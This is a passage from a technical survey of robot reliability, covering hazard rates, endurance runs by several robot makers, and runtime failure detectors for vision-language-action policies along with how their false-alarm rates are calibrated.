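There was no sign that a failure made the next attempt more likely to fail. The policy that puts the cube in the tray succeeded in 8 of the 13 attempts that came straight after one of its own failures (62%), compared with 60% of all its attempts. It succeeded in 6 of the 10 where nobody had reset the scene in between. The sample is small, however, and 8 out of 13 is compatible with a true success rate from about 36% to 82%. In an earlier session, the policy for bringing the cube back had failed twice in a row from the same state, each time hovering one or two centimetres above the cube.

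How much failures cluster probably depends on the task. A fresh attempt at picking up a single cube may start from a slightly different position and go better, but an awkward pile of objects in a bin stays awkward until something moves it. Tommoro's rule of shuffling the bins after five interventions in a row makes sense only if such piles cause repeated failures. Arkhangelskiy allows for some dependence by treating a whole episode as one observation when calculating intervals, since the items in it share the same starting scene and view. Treating every item as independent makes the intervals too narrow.

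The same sessions show why a count of interventions is not enough. When the robot asked for help after two failures, it used 10.4 seconds of a person's time per success, compared with 2.3 seconds when it continued without asking. Most of that time is not evidence against asking for help, because only 0.8 of the 10.4 seconds came from stops that the robot did not otherwise need. The person spent most of the rest dealing with cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, including one repair that took 130 seconds. The mean time between interventions would count that repair the same as a two-second nudge, so testers should record how long each intervention took and what caused it.

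### Failure rates that change during a run

Motors warm up, cameras work loose and grippers wear, so a robot may be more likely to fail in its tenth hour than in its first. Engineers describe this with a hazard rate, h(t), which is the chance of failure per unit of time at time t for a robot that has not failed before then. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of lasting t hours is e⁻ʰᵗ, and 100 runs of one hour are as informative as one run of 100 hours.

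If the hazard rate rises, short runs can be badly misleading. Suppose it starts at zero and rises by 0.02 per hour with every hour of running. The chance of lasting t hours is then e to the power −0.01t². A team that only runs one-hour tests, and restores the robot to its original condition before each, would see about one failure in 100 tests. If it assumed a constant hazard rate, its predictions for longer runs would be far too optimistic:

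| Length of run | Predicted chance of no failure | True chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% | 99% |
| 8 hours | 92% | 53% |
| 24 hours | 79% | 0.3% |

More one-hour tests would only make the team more confident in the wrong prediction, so a test should last as long as the robot has to work between maintenance visits, even if that leaves time for fewer runs.

An average over a long run can also obscure a rising intervention rate. For example, two robots that each need help ten times in ten hours both have a mean time between interventions of one hour. The first might need help once every hour, while the second needs none for four hours and then 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 times over the next six. Half of the second robot's interventions come in the last two hours, so we should expect it to need more than one in the eleventh.

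A tester can check for this with the Laplace test, which averages the times at which the interventions happened. The average is 5 hours for the steady robot, which is the middle of the run, and about 7.7 hours for the other. If ten interventions happened at a constant rate, their average would fall within 1.8 hours of the midpoint in 95% of runs, so ten are enough to detect a trend this strong. The test needs the time of every intervention, which few published results include. *Habilis-β* does give a timeline of successes, timeouts and aborts for each one-hour run, but an hour is too short for most kinds of wear to show.

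### Endurance runs

Some robots have run for far longer than an hour. If the hazard rate is constant, a run of length T without any intervention shows with 95% confidence that the mean time between interventions is at least about T/3. This lower bound is about 2.7 hours for an eight-hour shift and three days for a nine-day run. Most published accounts of endurance runs leave out the information needed to apply this rule.

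π*0.6, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, made espresso for the 13 hours that Gao and colleagues list. The duration alone doesn't show whether anyone had to help. If nobody did, the mean time between interventions was probably more than 4.3 hours, which would be a very good result for a robot arm that handles cups and coffee grounds. The STRANDS project's mobile robots ran for a combined 104 days, an average of 26 days per deployment. These deployments are good evidence about the everyday troubles of robots working among people, but much weaker evidence about what happens on the hundredth day of one deployment. A robot that drives around a building also faces different problems from an arm that has to grasp things.

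Brett Adcock, founder of the robot company Figure, announced on 19 October 2026 that a Figure 03 humanoid had walked on a treadmill for nine days. It had covered 348 miles in about 1.2 million steps, an average of 1.6 miles an hour. Adcock described the test as a side project meant to push the robot until something broke. The robot was still walking when he posted the figures, according to *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03* (Schock, 2026). If it never fell, the chance of a fall on that treadmill was below about 1 in 400,000 per step.

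Figure's nine-day walk is a useful test of wear in the legs, where one would expect a rising hazard rate, but a much less demanding test of balance and perception. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) points out that the robot carried no load and met no obstacles, and that a visible cable suggests it was not running on its own battery. Figure did not specify whether one robot walked for all nine days, or whether anyone stopped it for maintenance.

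Figure's parcel-sorting run in May 2026 came closer to real work. Its humanoids handled 249,560 parcels in about 200 hours, according to Le Fil Robotique, or one every 2.9 seconds. Heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that a robot averaged 2.83 seconds per parcel in an earlier ten-hour contest against an intern. These figures give no sign that the work slowed much over the longer run, although the two tests may have differed in other ways. The total does not show how many parcels the robots mishandled.

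The robots worked in turns of three to four hours, so no single robot worked for 200 hours. After the first day, Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* quoted Adcock as reporting "zero failures". But Particle News' *Figure AI's Humanoids Run 24+ Hours Autonomously in Livestreamed Warehouse Test* describes a procedure in which a robot that developed a problem walked to maintenance while another took over, so the station could keep sorting even if a robot failed. That would satisfy a customer, but anyone studying the stability of the policy needs to know how often robots failed.

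In November 2026 Xiaomi announced that its humanoids had completed an eight-hour shift in a working car factory, at a station that sorts side covers for centre consoles. According to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026), they met the production requirements for a full day and corrected their own errors. Xiaomi also claimed that they needed no human intervention (Maxam, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, 2026). Two humanoids worked alongside other mobile robots, and a blog post cited by Maxam puts charging stops at about three and six hours into the shift. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) mentions doubts about how much autonomy the company's video shows.

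Xiaomi did not publish the number of parts or the success rate for the shift. In March its robots succeeded 90.2% of the time over three hours of fitting nuts, and by July the company was reporting 98% on some tasks, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). If the robots sorted one part a minute at 98%, they would have failed about ten times in the shift, but they could have corrected all ten failures themselves and finished without help. Readers could judge how close the shift came to needing a person if they had the number of failures and corrections.

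The robot maker AgiBot has released more figures for one of its factory deployments in a press release carried by AAP. The company reports a success rate above 99.9%, up to 310 units an hour, and downtime losses below 4% over 140 hours of cumulative operation. At 310 units an hour, a 99.9% success rate would allow about 43 failures in that time, and 4% downtime would mean up to 5.6 hours of stoppages. The company describes human intervention as "minimal" but does not say how often it occurred. Because the hours are cumulative, they may come from many separate shifts, which would not reveal a hazard rate that rises over several days.

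Companies also choose which runs to announce. A robot with a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks in a row has a 75% chance of doing so at least once in three tries, and a video of the successful try wouldn't show how many failures came before it. This is less of a concern for Figure's parcel run because people could watch it live, before anyone knew how it would end.

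## Can a failing run be detected in time?

A robot that works for hours without supervision needs to stop or call for help when a run goes wrong. A runtime failure detector is a program that runs alongside the policy and warns of such failures. At every policy step, it computes a score from data the robot already has, such as camera images, planned actions or the policy's internal activations (the numbers its network computes between image and action). It raises an alarm when the score first passes a threshold.

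### Scoring a detector

Testers score a failure detector by counting how many failed runs and how many successful runs set off its alarm. These counts ignore timing, so a detector can do well by waiting until the robot runs out of time. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied 262 failures, all of them simulated runs that hit a limit of 220 steps, so counting steps separated failures from successes perfectly. One detector, which measured how long the gripper had barely moved, had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs but only 0.637 on the early part of each run.

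In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) count an alarm as early only if it comes at or before the moment the mistake becomes apparent or a person would take over. Even such an alarm can come too late, because a run may become unrecoverable before anything looks wrong.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured when recovery becomes impossible. They saved the simulator's state throughout each run, restarted several times from every saved state, and looked for the latest one that still gave at least a 50% chance of success. OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, failed 66 of 481 disturbed tasks. If the policy carried on unaided, only 14 of the 66 runs contained such a state, typically around step 44. A scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, lets go and backs off before the policy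 resumes, raised the number to 33 and the typical step to 64. The gripper-movement detector raised its alarms at step 133 on average.

The script did not always help. When the researchers added strong noise to the policy's actions, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 of 87 to 41. So whether an alarm comes in time depends on what the robot does after it.

### Four warning signals

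**Unfamiliar observations.** *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a detector that compares two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs differ more when an observation is unfamiliar. However, a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, so a large difference doesn't necessarily mean the run will fail.

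**Disagreement among sampled actions.** A diffusion policy can produce different plans from the same image. FIPER samples many plans, divides the space around the gripper into cells, and calculates the entropy of how the plans are spread across them. If four of eight plans go left around a bottle and four go right, the entropy is 1 bit. If all eight end up in different cells, it is 3 bits. Variance would be a poor substitute because it can be larger when the plans split between two clear options, which is harmless, than when they scatter. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) instead compares each plan with the previous one where they overlap in time, and adds up the differences during the run.

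**Internal features.** A small network can learn to recognise failing runs from the policy's activations. It usually needs failed runs as training data.

**Lack of progress.** A detector that relies on unfamiliar images or disagreement between plans would probably miss Cowling's motionless arm, because the arm's view hardly changes and its plans may all be to hold still. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the task remains from π0.5's activations, using a linear formula fitted to successful runs. If those runs last 200 steps on average, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. An estimate that 70% remains at that step would put the robot 45 percentage points behind schedule. The method had an AUROC of 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones. Agia shows a video of the run to a vision-language model and asks whether the robot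 is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds to answer on average, which is acceptable for a stalled arm but too slow for a slipping bottle.

The signals also differ in how well they transfer to new tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested FIPER's two scores on tasks that the policy had trained on but the detector had not. The observation score's AUROC was 0.661, compared with 0.874 when the detector's training covered all the tasks. The action score's AUROC was 0.843, compared with 0.793. The observation score probably did worse because every image of a new task is unfamiliar to the detector.

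### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Most of these detectors set their threshold by conformal calibration. In its simplest form, for a false-alarm rate of 5%, it works as follows:

1. Collect 99 successful runs and record the highest score in each.
2. Sort these 99 peaks and use the 95th lowest as the threshold.
3. Raise an alarm whenever a new run's score exceeds it.

A new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of landing above the threshold. The method needs no equations and no failed runs. But the guarantee does not cover missed failures, so a random score would satisfy it while catching about 5% of failures.

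The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have collected. With any one set of 99 runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new run could just as well have been one of the calibration runs. If someone dims the lights, every image becomes a little less familiar and successful runs score higher, but the threshold stays the same. In Podolinsky and colleagues' 14 experiments, one type of conformal threshold met its false-alarm target 57% to 71% of the time on familiar tasks, which is unsurprising because the guarantee holds only on average. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the target at most 21% of the time.

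Their own method also uses failed runs. It looks for a threshold that, with 90% confidence, keeps false alarms below one limit and early detections above another, and returns none if it cannot find one. For false-alarm limits between 15% and 50%, it returned none in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments. The thresholds it returned met both limits on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks they met the false-alarm limit only 40% to 86% of the time.

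### FIPER's two-signal rule

FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. It therefore raises no alarm when the policy is confident in an unfamiliar scene or briefly uncertain in a familiar one.

Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped block) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They tried three kinds of threshold: a constant, a band that follows the average successful run, and a separate threshold for each step. The results are averages over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%:

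| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs stopped | Average alarm time, as a share of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both signals | band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signals | separate for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either signal | constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either signal | band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either signal | separate for each step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

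The often-quoted 91% figure comes with needless stops in about a third of successful runs. The conformal guarantee does not apply when each step has its own threshold, because every step adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent steps and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, a successful run would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

The guarantee does apply to the constant and the band, but their false-alarm rates of 13% and 16% are well above the average target of 5.5%. Most test runs took place under altered conditions, such as different block sizes, which the guarantee does not cover. Römer and colleagues also trained the observation score on the same runs they used for calibration, which rules out a strict guarantee. They had only ten calibration runs for each real task, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11.

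Römer and colleagues suggest using the either-signal rule when a failure could endanger people or damage expensive items. The rule catches nearly every failure, but it also stops the robot in 82% or 95% of successful runs, so the robot would get little work done. The constant threshold is therefore the only practical version.

Sentinel, a detector for diffusion policies that Agia and others first published in 2024, also raises an alarm if either of its two parts does, but with far fewer false alarms. In 20 real runs of a chair-pushing task, 10 of which failed, the comparison of overlapping plans caught 8 failures with one false alarm, and GPT-4o caught 9 with none. Together they caught all 10 with one false alarm. Combining them this way works here because each part rarely raises a false alarm by itself. Still, one false alarm in ten successful runs is compatible with an underlying false-alarm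 rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

### Alarms from sparse internal features

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, try to explain an alarm as well as raise it. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the policy's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. They give a feature a name, such as "gripper closing next", only if the named fact is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active. The alarm is a weighted sum based on how long the named features have been active and how often they switch on and off.

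With π0.5 on four simulated tasks, this detector caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A detector that used all the activations caught 95% of failures, with false alarms in 6% of successful runs. With the named features, the median alarm came 10 steps after the failure had begun, compared with 25 steps for the full activations, so both detectors mostly detected failures rather than predicting them.

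Results were weaker elsewhere. For LingBot-VLA, another vision-language-action model, the AUROC was 0.58 for lifting a pot and 0.72 for pressing a bell, although this test used only the opening frames of each run. On a real arm controlled by π0.5, the AUROC was 0.70 for putting a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, neither clearly better than chance. On the stove task, the best variant raised one false alarm and caught 8 of 11 failures, typically about two seconds before the operator stepped in. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak real-arm results to short recordings, since the operator usually ended a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong.

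The explanations are not yet reliable either. A language model wrote a short diagnosis from the active features and identified the type of failure correctly in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

Early warning on unfamiliar tasks seems to be the hardest part of failure detection. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their detector on activations from before each failure and scored it by the share of failures it caught early at false-alarm rates up to 40%. Random alarms at the start of each run would score 20 out of 100. On a real robot, the detector scored 48 on familiar tasks but only 26 on unfamiliar ones.

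### False alarms over a long run

A false-alarm rate of 5% per episode means about 50 needless stops in 1,000 successful episodes. A short trial can miss this problem, because 20 successful episodes have a 36% chance of producing no false alarms.

A robot that attempts 120 half-minute tasks an hour and completes 99% of them fails about 1.2 times an hour, so without false alarms it needs help about every 50 minutes. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate adds about six needless stops an hour. If each stop needs a person, the time between interventions drops to about 8 minutes, and only about one alarm in six is real even if the detector catches every failure. At FIPER's 35% false-alarm rate, there would be about 42 needless stops an hour.

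Limiting needless stops to about one per eight-hour shift would require a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Conformal calibration can guarantee that rate only with at least 999 successful runs, all recorded under the conditions of use. The detector would also miss more failures, because the lower false-alarm rate requires a higher alarm threshold.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when stopping and resetting the robot saves time. They assumed that a typical successful episode takes a tenth as long as a reset. In 1,000 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT, about 137 would fail, and an ideal detector that stopped them immediately would save as much time as about 31 resets take. Each false alarm adds a reset and a repeated attempt, so 24 to 29 false alarms would cancel that saving, a false-alarm rate of about 3%. For π0.5, the break-even rate was 2.0% to 2.4%.

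Real detectors did worse because they missed failures or raised alarms late. When used with OpenVLA-OFT, the gripper-movement detector would have needed a false-alarm rate below 1.0% to break even. Its threshold was set for a rate of 5%, but the rate on new runs was 7.25%. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset reduced the extra penalty by a factor of 3 to 13 across the detectors, but no detector clearly did better than never intervening on the two main sets of tests.

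These figures apply to failures that only waste time. If a timely alarm also prevented damage equivalent to one reset per failure, the ideal detector would save about 168 resets instead of 31, and the benefit of detection would easily outweigh the losses from a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Alarms from control theory

A control-theoretic alarm uses knowledge of what keeps the system stable. It can go off when a Lyapunov function stops decreasing or when the state gets close to the edge of a verified region.

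The machine with the cubic term starts at zero, and its safe region ends at 1. A bias of 0.03 is harmless, but a bias of 0.04 eventually drives the machine out of the region. The Lyapunov function x² rises from the first step in both cases, so an alarm triggered by that rise would also stop the harmless run. An alarm at x = 0.7 never goes off with a bias of 0.03, but with 0.04 it goes off at about step 148, roughly 25 steps before the machine leaves the region. If a backup controller can remove the bias within those steps, the machine recovers.

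A rising value can be harmless for other reasons too. In *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026), the stability condition covered two steps at a time, so a learned Lyapunov function could rise at isolated steps even though the system reached its target.

To use such alarms, an engineer needs a measurement of the state and a function or region verified for the real dynamics. A camera-based robot rarely has either. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) instead learn an approximate safe region from about 500 runs per task in a reconstructed scene, of which roughly 40% are failures. The region depends on whether the object is visible, recognisable and graspable. It has no formal guarantee, and they expect it to hold only for changes like those in the reconstruction, such as moving an object by up to 5 cm.

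*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its barrier function is at least 1 in every unsafe state and should not rise on average during a run. The detector starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it at each step by 1 + λ × (change in the barrier function), where λ sets the sensitivity. With λ = 2 and a rise of 0.05 at every step, the evidence grows by 10% a step and passes 20 after 32 steps. A single rise of 0.05 followed by an equal fall leaves it at 0.99.

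If the barrier function does not rise on average, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the run lasts. An eight-hour shift could therefore count as one episode, with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. If each task had its own 5% chance, nearly 50 false alarms would be expected over the shift. The method needs no calibration runs or equations for the dynamics.

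The evidence can shrink during hours of normal operation, which delays any later alarm. If it has fallen to 0.01, the same steady rise takes 80 steps to set off the alarm instead of 32. Cao, Wu and colleagues adjust λ during the run, which may limit the delay. The barrier function is also learned, so an alarm may mean that the function was wrong from the start rather than that the robot is in danger.
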